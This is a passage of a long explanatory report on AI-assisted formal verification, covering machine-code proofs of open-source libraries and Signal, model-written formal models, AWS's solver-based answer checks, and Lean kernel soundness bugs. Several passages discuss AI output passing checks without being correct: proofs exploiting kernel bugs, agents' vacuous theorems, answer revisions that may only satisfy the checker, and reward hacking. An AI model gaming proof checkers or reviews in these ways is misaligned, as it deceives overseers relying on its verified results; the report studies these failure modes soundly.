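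Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal, and one of the four was a false axiom about processor instructions. SymCrypt's axioms could be false in the same way. Cryspen fixed two faults in its ML-DSA code in March, according to Symbolic Software (2026). Cryspen now issues a security advisory for every release that fixes a bug, under the policy in its *libcrux 0.0.4*.

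### An older program as the specification

Most software has no published standard, but there is often an older program that people rely on. If a model makes that program faster or translates it into another language, an equivalence checker can compare the two versions. It runs both on the same unknown input, expresses the results as formulas, and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which they differ. If the solver returns "unsat", the two versions always agree. *sail-x86* (2026) uses this method for short pieces of machine code that a model has tried to shorten. Both versions must leave the same values in memory and in every register that later code uses. If the solver needs more than 60 seconds, the check is inconclusive.

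In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 C loops so that each pass handled eight array elements. For 125 of the loops, at least one rewritten version passed tests on random inputs. The checker Alive2 then proved that 57 of those were equivalent to the originals and 37 were not, but could not decide the other 31. In one of the 37, the original read an array only under certain conditions, while the new version always read it. The extra reads can access invalid memory, but the tests had shown no difference.

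Taneja and colleagues' proofs assume that arrays never overlap and that the number of loop passes is a multiple of eight. The first assumption is needed because overlap can change the result when a loop is rewritten to read eight elements before writing any. Suppose a loop sets a[i] to b[i] + 1, all the memory contains zeros, and b begins one position before a in the same memory. Over eight passes, the original loop reads each value it has just written and produces 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, while the rewritten loop produces eight 1s.

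Their proofs are also bounded, which means they cover only a fixed number of passes, here one pass of the new loop. For example, the original loop might multiply the elements of an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. The new loop, which handles eight elements per pass, should start with the factors 2 to 16 and add 16 to each after every pass. If the model left out the addition, the first eight results would still be right, and a check of one pass would miss the error. A test on a longer array would easily catch it, so it helps that Taneja and colleagues ran tests first. A proof for any number of passes would need an invariant that relates the two loops. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, describes formally verifying all such transformations at scale as resource-intensive and still an open problem.

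An equivalence proof also requires the new program to keep the original's bugs. If a model translated the faulty FrodoKEM comparison into C, the C version would pass the check only if it accepted the same unequal arrays. However, where the original's behaviour is undefined, Alive2 accepts any behaviour from the new version. The method works best when the older program is right and the rewrite introduces the mistake, as with the SHAKE bug, which arose when engineers moved the code from C to Rust.

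## Compiled open-source libraries and libsignal: proving chosen security properties

The SymCrypt proofs are about Rust source code, so relying on them also requires trusting the tools that translate that code into Lean and compile it to machine code. Two projects from late 2026 instead prove theorems about compiled programs. In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries do not crash. In November, Google DeepMind reported proofs about the code that encrypts messages in Signal. These are the largest demonstrations so far, with about 180 million and 6.5 million lines of proof respectively. Both projects proved a few chosen security properties, and neither showed that the software is correct in every respect.

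### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library comes with small test programs that take arbitrary bytes from the fuzzer and pass them to the library's functions. A test for a C version of linear search could look like this:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  if (size == 0) return 0;
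  size_t n = size - 1;
  size_t i = find(data + 1, n, data[0]);
  assert(i <= n);
  return 0;
}
```

The first byte is x, the number to look for, and the other n bytes are the array. The `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false. A fuzzer reports any input that causes a crash or a failed assertion.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the team turned fuzz tests into proofs. The theorem for each test guarantees that, for every input below 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error such as reading past the end of an array. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved such theorems for 239 tests.

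Starting from existing tests also reduced the risk that Claude would choose a convenient specification. The tests already determined which functions to call and what to assert, so Claude didn't have to guess what the developers wanted.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical size of 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The SymCrypt proofs needed about 7 lines per line of Rust, which usually compiles to several instructions. According to Anthropic, the work took only a few weeks.

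The project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote patches for bugs it found, and where a proof needed a patch, the theorem covers only the patched code. Claude could not complete proofs for some tests. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those tests, along with the proofs for tests that needed no changes to the code.

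### A program that never crashes can still be wrong

The theorem for the example test is much weaker than the specification of linear search. The table shows which versions of `find` would satisfy it. In the middle column, the test has a second assertion, that a[i] equals x whenever i is below n.

| Version of `find` | Test as written | Test with the second assertion | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
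| Ordinary linear search | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Reads one element past the end | violated | violated | violated |
| Always returns 0 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Always returns n | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Returns the last match | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

To rule out the last two versions, the test would have to check every element before position i, which amounts to writing out the full specification. Few fuzz tests do this, because their main purpose is to find crashes. A login check that accepts every password would also pass a test that looks only for crashes.

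Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind, defining logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. It notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The team tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. But a search that finds no logic bugs gives much weaker assurance than a proof that there are none.

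Functional correctness is the much stronger property that a program computes exactly what its specification describes. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, establishes this property for about 8,700 lines of C. The Anthropic project also did some work toward functional correctness. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

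The no-crash theorems are still valuable because many of these libraries read untrusted files, and attackers often use memory errors to take control of a program. But each theorem covers a library only as the test uses it. An application may call other functions, or the same ones in a different order, and hit a memory error that the test could never trigger.

### What leaves the trusted base, and what enters it

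A proof about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) illustrates why this matters for zkVMs, systems that prove to others that a program ran correctly. The researchers had an agent search for source code changes that preserve a program's meaning but that a known compiler bug could turn into a security hole. Someone reviewing only the source would have no reason to reject such a change.

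The usual alternative is to prove the compiler correct, as in CompCert. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved CompCert's proofs from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The main theorem guarantees that if the C program has no undefined behavior, the compiled program does only what the C program allows. Users still have to trust the preprocessor and the linker, which run before and after the verified part. They also have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime and an ordinary C compiler, because the verified compiler is built with them.

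A proof about the finished program avoids all of these. It can also cover code that source-level proofs usually leave out, such as the calculation in Lean's runtime that overflowed in lean-zip. A statically linked program contains the library code it needs, including its runtime, so a proof that the program never crashes would have to cover that calculation.

In exchange, the trusted base now includes a formal model of the processor. The model represents the machine's state as the contents of its registers and memory, and defines how each instruction changes that state. On a 64-bit RISC-V processor, for example, the instruction `add a0, a1, a2` sets register a0 to (a1 + a2) mod 2⁶⁴. If the model's designers left out "mod 2⁶⁴", registers in the model could hold numbers of any size, and the kernel would accept a proof that missed an overflow like the one in Lean's runtime.

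The model must also describe how Linux starts a program, gives it memory and delivers its input. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes machine-code proofs because one model can serve every programming language, but considers the trusted part "still huge". Keles also wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". That is good advice for these two projects, since a reader could easily take "123 verified libraries" to mean 123 bug-free libraries.

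Anthropic's model covers single-threaded, statically linked programs with a fixed amount of memory. It leaves out code loaded separately at startup, faulty hardware, and errors between threads running at once. The programs run on RISC-V with musl, a small C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger C library that their programs load at startup.

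This last limitation partly undoes the benefit of removing the compiler. An x86 computer runs a different compiled program, which a different part of the compiler produces from the same source. The RISC-V proof is good evidence that the source code handles memory safely, but it doesn't cover the x86 program.

The security firm Zellic is working on x86 directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a model in Lean and a proof that covers a small glibc program from start to finish. This is much harder, even for the function that compares two strings. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, 4 of them branches, while the glibc version Zellic had to analyse has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The proof assumes one specific processor and a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory. The theorem also allows the program to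 crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins.

### The code behind Signal's messages

Signal's encryption code is in a library called libsignal. When two people start a conversation, their phones agree on a secret key in a handshake called PQXDH, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys.

A simplified ratchet shows what this achieves. Each new key is kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ), where H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the phone deletes kₙ afterwards. If a thief steals k₅, the earlier keys and the messages they protected remain safe, which is called forward secrecy. However, the thief can compute k₆ and every later key, so the phones must regularly mix in new secrets that the thief doesn't know. New messages are then safe again, which is called post-compromise security.

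Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties. They also proved that the handshake keeps its key secret and provides authentication, which means that an attacker can't impersonate either of the two people. Some of their proofs are symbolic, which means they treat encryption as impossible to break without the key. Others are computational. These model attackers as programs with limited time and assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

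A protocol's design can have all these properties while its code breaks them, for example by reusing an old key. DeepMind's proofs connect the properties to compiled code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. Chaudhuri and colleagues call them the first such proofs for the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation.

AlphaProof Code, named after an earlier DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems, divides the work among agents. One agent writes the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Others write the proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification.

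The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust. That is a lot to review, given how long the false assumptions in libshrincs's few hundred lines went unnoticed.

The proofs also leave out large parts of Signal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), they cover a small program that uses libsignal for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* also lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side channels and key generation as exclusions. Key generation matters because predictable keys would let an attacker read messages even if everything else worked. Unlike the Anthropic project, this one found no new flaws in the code it covered.

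A separate project, Signal Shot, starts from libsignal's Rust source. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) presented the plan in April. The plan is to translate the Rust into Lean with Aeneas, the tool used for SymCrypt, and prove the result correct with the help of AI. According to slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation, the participants first verify the protocols and the individual functions separately, and then connect the two.

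Signal Shot's approach requires trusting Aeneas and the Rust compiler, but its proofs should be easier to maintain than the machine-code proofs. A new compiler version can change thousands of instructions even if the source stays the same, and those proofs then have to be rechecked and probably repaired.

### When an agent writes its own model of a program

In the projects above, a proof concerns either the compiled program or a translation that a tool produced by fixed rules. Having a language model read the code and write its own formal model is much quicker. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a prominent example from September 2026. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Opus 5.5 used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen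 at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which concurrent operations run.

Some people who replied to Cherny's post concluded that verification now takes only a prompt. Others dismissed the exercise as play-acting and argued that nobody knew what the proofs covered. Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification call the critics half right. The bugs were real, and writing a formal model is a good way to find bugs because it forces the writer to spell out assumptions. But the proofs are about Claude's interpretation of the code, so they would not cover an error path that Claude overlooked when it wrote the model.

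The two sides were judging different claims. A developer can confirm a bug by reproducing it in the real program, even if the model is inaccurate elsewhere. Showing that the program has no bugs of a certain kind requires a model that matches it in every respect relevant to those bugs. Cherny's result is strong evidence that this method finds bugs, but it doesn't establish that the repaired toolkit is correct.

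Tolmach and Klaus support their view with results from SysMoBench, a benchmark for formal models of real systems. Leading language models wrote formal descriptions that scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. When the SysMoBench team asked Claude to model how the distributed database Etcd uses the Raft algorithm, Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Claude's model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

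Another mistake was in the model of ZooKeeper, a coordination service whose servers vote for a leader. The real code stores one vote per server and overwrites it when the server changes its vote, but the model kept the old votes. Suppose there are three servers. Server 1 votes for A and then switches to B, server 2 votes for A, and server 3 votes for B. In the real code, B wins by two votes to one. If the model counts every vote it has stored, A and B each have two, so both appear to have a majority. An agent could then try to fix a problem that the real system doesn't have.

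Runtime Verification sells verification services, so it has an interest in arguing that prompts aren't enough, but the SysMoBench results came from other researchers. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code by fixed rules where possible, because fixing a faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. A check that takes less effort is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

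*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used this check on a large scale. Opus 5.5 translated functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, into Lean line by line. Each translation had to agree with the original on at least 50,000 difficult inputs before agents tried to prove anything about it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed a review by a second agent, and the project had covered 16% of CPython. It had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

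In the first round, fewer than half of the functions the reviewer examined were acceptable, although all the proofs were valid. A typical theorem stated that any number the function returns is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. For each theorem, the reviewer now asks whether a broken version of the function would also satisfy it.

Some copies were wrong even after testing. The copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, which converts data to text, assumed that the computer never runs out of memory, so a theorem that held for the copy was false for Python. Andrews and Zhang therefore also test every accepted statement against the real Python.

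A similar difference appeared in Anthropic's project. Claude also used Rust to write an interpreter for part of Python, and proved in Verus that it matched a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The new interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

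## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: an SMT solver applied to chatbot answers

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with a written policy, such as a staff handbook or an airline's refund rules. Unlike a program, a chatbot's answer has no exact meaning that a verifier can work with until it is translated into logic. The service uses language models for the translation and an SMT solver to check the result against the policy. The company released it in August 2025 with a post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In the main evaluation by the company's own researchers, the service rarely approved a wrong answer, but it also failed to confirm 85% of the correct ones.

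### From a handbook to a verdict

The service translates the policy once, in advance, and then translates and checks each answer (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*). According to a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, the service splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

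According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a variable can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal or one of a list of named options. Each variable has an English description, which the models later use to match a customer's words to it.

Suppose a company grants parental leave to employees with at least 12 months of full-time service, and to nobody else. An employee who has worked there full-time for nine months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that leave is due. The service translates the facts in the question into premises and the chatbot's answer into a claim. In the solver's language, the check could look like this:

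```
(declare-const isFullTime Bool)
(declare-const tenureMonths Int)
(declare-const eligible Bool)
; rule from the policy
(assert (= eligible (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12))))
; premises from the question
(assert isFullTime)
(assert (= tenureMonths 9))
; claim from the answer
(assert eligible)
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "unsat". The rule makes `eligible` true only if `tenureMonths` is at least 12, and here it is 9. If the last assertion is `(not eligible)` instead, the solver returns "sat". The two results together determine the verdict:

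| With the claim | With its opposite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | Valid: the claim follows from the rules and premises |
| unsat | sat | Invalid: the claim contradicts them |
| sat | sat | Satisfiable: they leave the claim open |
| unsat | unsat | Impossible: the rules and premises conflict with each other |

The chatbot's answer is therefore Invalid. For an employee with 18 months of service, the same answer would be Valid.

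The verdict depends on how the rule expresses "and to nobody else". AWS recommends writing most rules in an if-then form, and its leave example is `(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`. This rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of tenure eligible, but it doesn't exclude anyone else. For the employee with nine months, both queries would return "sat", and the verdict would be Satisfiable. One of AWS's suggestions for that verdict is to send the answer with a caveat, so the employee could still receive the wrong answer.

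When a rule says who qualifies for something, people assume without noticing that no one else does. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* uses the policy "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" and labels an answer that grants leave after three months Invalid. That verdict is correct only if the formal rule also excludes everyone with less than a year of service.

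A solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, for a total of $35.75. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents that are worth a dollar each. Using them cuts the discount to 25%, which raises the pre-tax total to $38.125, but 15 credits cost $9 and cover $15 of that. With 10% tax on the remaining $23.125 and the $9, the senior pays $35.34, so $35.40 is enough.

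The solver found this way in and returned Satisfiable, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer. But the solver's result depends on interpreting "final expense", the amount the policy taxes, as what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the whole $38.125 fee, the visit would cost $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right.

### One mistranslated phrase

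If a translation has a syntax error, the solver can't run it and the model can try again, but a translation that runs with the wrong meaning produces a normal-looking verdict. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that a model may translate "2 years" as `tenureMonths = 2` instead of 24. If the chatbot had correctly told an employee with two years of full-time service that leave was due, the solver would return Invalid. AWS recommends putting the conversion in the variable's description.

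To catch such errors, the service has three language models translate the same text, and the solver checks whether their translations are logically equivalent. The confidence score is the share of translations that agree. By default, the service reports the translation as ambiguous unless all three agree. Even a score of 1.0 doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because the models can all be wrong and still agree.

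The models are especially likely to agree on a wrong result if the mistake is in the policy's translation, which they all use. The leave example contains such a mistake. The policy requires 12 months of full-time service, but the rule requires that the employee is currently full-time and has 12 months of service of any kind. If an employee worked part-time for six months and has worked full-time for the nine months since, all three models should set `isFullTime` to true and enter 15 for `tenureMonths`, because the description AWS recommends for that variable counts every month of continuous employment. If the chatbot then says leave is due, the verdict is Valid with a confidence of 1.0, although the employee is three months short. The rule needs a variable that counts only full-time months.

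Exceptions cause similar trouble. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy, which denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation made both statements unconditional, so a question from such a passenger contradicted the translated policy and returned the verdict Impossible, which at least made the error visible.

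### What the 99% figure measures

The launch post doesn't define "verification accuracy". AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026). The closest published figure is for what Bayless and colleagues call soundness, which exceeded 99% in their benchmarks.

An and colleagues report the underlying counts. They adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. Their version has 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve. They made most of these 186 by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a condition or changing yes to no. They ran each case three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the automatic translations of the policies. The table compares the service with some of the alternatives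 they tested.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| AWS service, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| AWS service, single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Language-model judge, three votes agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
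| LINC, an earlier system with a theorem prover | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several model answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% |

Soundness here is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, or 1 − 10/1,689 for the service's default setting. A checker would score 100% on this measure if it approved nothing and 67% if it approved everything. Accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong.

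An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its score on their measure by abstaining. They chose the measure because companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how often a conversation will end in a wrong approval. A correct answer that the service doesn't confirm can go to a human or back to the chatbot for revision. Avoiding wrong approvals is a sensible priority for a bank or an insurer, but "99% accuracy" is a misleading name for the result.

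The share of approved answers that are wrong depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, as well as on the service's error rates. In this test, a third of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If a chatbot were wrong only 5% of the time and the service's error rates stayed the same, then out of every 1,000 answers the service would approve about 142 correct ones and one wrong one.

The language-model judge approved three times as many wrong answers as the service did, but also more than twice as many correct ones, so its approvals were nearly as reliable. Much of the service's advantage in soundness came from approving fewer answers. When the researchers gave the judge the extracted rules instead of the policy document, its soundness rose to 98.9% without a solver.

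Human review of the policy seems to help more. After people spent several hours correcting the rules for the Ryanair policy, wrong approvals on 62 test cases fell from two to none, and the service confirmed 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11. The test was small, and the reviewers had run some of the cases while making their corrections.

The solver can also help a chatbot improve its answers. For a Satisfiable verdict, it supplies one scenario in which the answer is true and another in which it is false, so the chatbot can add the missing condition. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of such revision raised the share of answers judged Valid from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged the answers, so the revisions might have helped them pass without making them more accurate. A separate test gives some reassurance, because even after up to ten revisions the service approved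 an answer to only one of the 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents. The three-vote language-model judge approved answers to nine of them.

### Checking the steps of an argument

A solver can also check the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into logic and uses Z3 to test whether it follows from the earlier ones. If a step neither follows from nor contradicts them, a language model looks for extra premises that would make it follow, drawing on the source document or common sense rather than a fixed policy.

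In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model's next step is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The step follows once the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The paper says that the system would report a contradiction if the step had been "at most 15". This is a small error, but it shows how easily people assume a formula implies more than it does. The premise only limits Charlie's age to at most 18, so Charlie could still be 15 or younger. A contradiction would require a second premise, that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one, which here is 17.

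The table gives the results for reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic exercises (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA).

| Dataset | Reasoning that passed | Right answers when it passed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On the logic exercises, which state their facts and rules explicitly, a pass was strong evidence that the answer was right. On the biomedical questions, a pass added only about three percentage points. One likely reason is that the system supplies missing premises itself, and the solver can reject a premise only if it conflicts with something already established. Feng and colleagues point out that "the sky is purple" could get through, so they have another language model review the premises. In the tax cases, that model rated 84%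 of the common-sense premises acceptable.

Feng and colleagues also returned the errors to the model and let it revise its reasoning. This mostly made the model better at writing reasoning that passed. On ProofWriter, the share of reasoning that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, the share of right answers rose by about one percentage point.

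Mistranslation does less harm when another check comes later. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) uses a similar method to help a model find loop invariants. The paper reports a manual inspection of 108 translated steps, which found that the translator sometimes left out a condition, such as a bound on a variable. Such a mistake can mislead the model and waste time, but the verifier still checks the finished invariant, whereas a chatbot's answer gets no such second check.

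### What a Valid verdict guarantees

In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. The solver proves only that the translated claims follow from the encoded rules and the translated premises. If both translations are right, the answer is consistent with the policy.

The proof covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be Valid. The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated text, but it only reports findings and doesn't block answers, so the application has to decide what to do. The service also doesn't protect against prompt injection, where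 someone plants text to manipulate a model.

The solver also cannot check whether the premises are true. If the employee with nine months of service claims to have 14, it will return Valid for the answer that leave is due. The rules themselves may be out of date or incomplete. In *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (AIwire, 2024), AWS's Rungta says "You don't have the rules of the entire world" and that it is hard to know whether the rules for a complex system are right.

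An answer can mislead even when it follows from correct rules and true premises. Suppose the chatbot tells an employee with 18 months of full-time service, "You can take parental leave if your manager approves." The policy entitles the employee to leave whether or not the manager approves, so the statement is logically true. But most people would conclude from it that approval is required. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that checks based on logic alone will always miss such cases. They propose having language models review the conclusions a solver has approved, because the models tend to draw the same unsupported inferences as people.

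## The false Collatz disproof and the Riemann hypothesis proof: when to believe a checked proof

In 2026, Lean's kernel accepted two startling proofs about open problems. In July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in the kernel. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It has 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, yet mathematicians had good reason to believe it within a day. Both proofs passed comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, and nanoda, a separately written checker. Telling them apart took further checks, some of which didn't exist in July.

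### How a false disproof passed

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July, Kumar published the disproof, which was written with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced it to a short proof of `False`. In Lean, `False` is a statement that should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` will also accept proofs of both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the fix as Lean 4.32.2 the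 same day.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its values. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because the trees appear inside another type, the list. The kernel handles a nested type by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its values never used, this step dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. Checking a Lean proof means checking types, so this omission was enough to let a false proof through.

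*Lean4Lean* (2024) had already noted that nested types were among the features added to the kernel for Lean 4, that this work introduced some soundness bugs, and that an earlier proof of the soundness of Lean's logic no longer directly applied. De Moura describes the July bug as a programming error, not a flaw in the logic. Ordinary source code couldn't trigger it, because Lean checks the argument before passing it to the kernel. Kumar's files used metaprogramming, which lets code inside a Lean file construct declarations and send them straight to the kernel.

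Comparator relies on the kernel to check the individual steps, so it didn't stop the proof. De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, give a small example of how the tool works. A trusted challenge file declares a number called `large` and the theorem 37 < `large`, with `sorry` in place of both the number and the proof. A submitted solution sets `large` to 38 and proves the theorem. Comparator compares the two statements and checks that the solution uses only permitted axioms. These checks protect against altered statements and hidden assumptions, but Lean's release notes warn that the July bug worked even against people who used comparator.

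Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Kumar's proof filled the skipped argument with an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so the proof passed only older versions of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

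A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was adapted from the kernel's. A second checker adds little protection where it copies the first. Even when two checkers are independent, multiplying their error rates would underestimate the risk, because someone who wants to cheat can look for a proof that exploits bugs in both.

### More bugs, found with the help of models

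Kumar's proof was one of several such findings in 2026. In March, Tristan Stérin used Claude to search for soundness bugs in proof assistants and found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. By September, people working with AI had found several in Lean too. The table combines the July cases with those in the Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

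| Fix released | Found by | Fault | Safeguard that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel allowed stray variables in one kind of declaration | comparator |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel skipped an argument of some nested types | an up-to-date nanoda |
| 14 September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | The kernel's answer could depend on earlier queries | nanoda |
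| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models | The kernel treated an undecided check as a "no" | probably lean4lean |
| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models | A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed | checkers that don't use Lean's runtime |

None of these safeguards would have caught all five faults. For example, Nanoda accepted the false proof based on the undecided check. But each fault left at least one safeguard working, which is a good reason to use several.

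According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the August release also fixed a second bug that could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

These bugs matter mainly when a proof comes from a person or AI model that might try to cheat, because exploiting them takes deliberately constructed input. People checking their own work face little risk. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, only "publicity stunts" that made it look that way. That is reassuring, although models do learn to exploit faulty checks in other kinds of training (reward hacking).

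Proving a false theorem doesn't always require a kernel bug. The security firm Trail of Bits made Lean appear to accept a few lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its post, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that Lean's definition of a function that extracts part of a text didn't match the compiled code. For a one-byte piece at a position far beyond the end, the definition gives an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. The tactic `native_decide` accepts results from compiled code, so combining the two results produced a contradiction. Irving had produced one in much the same way in 2025.

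Lean's editor showed check marks next to the theorem, but the command `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom, created by `native_decide`, after the three standard ones. Comparator can reject such a proof automatically. Its sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits only the three standard axioms.

### Why SMT solvers are harder to check

A bug in an SMT solver can do similar damage. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in cvc5, a widely used solver. The company found it while testing a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact about secret data without revealing the data. These programs do arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number.

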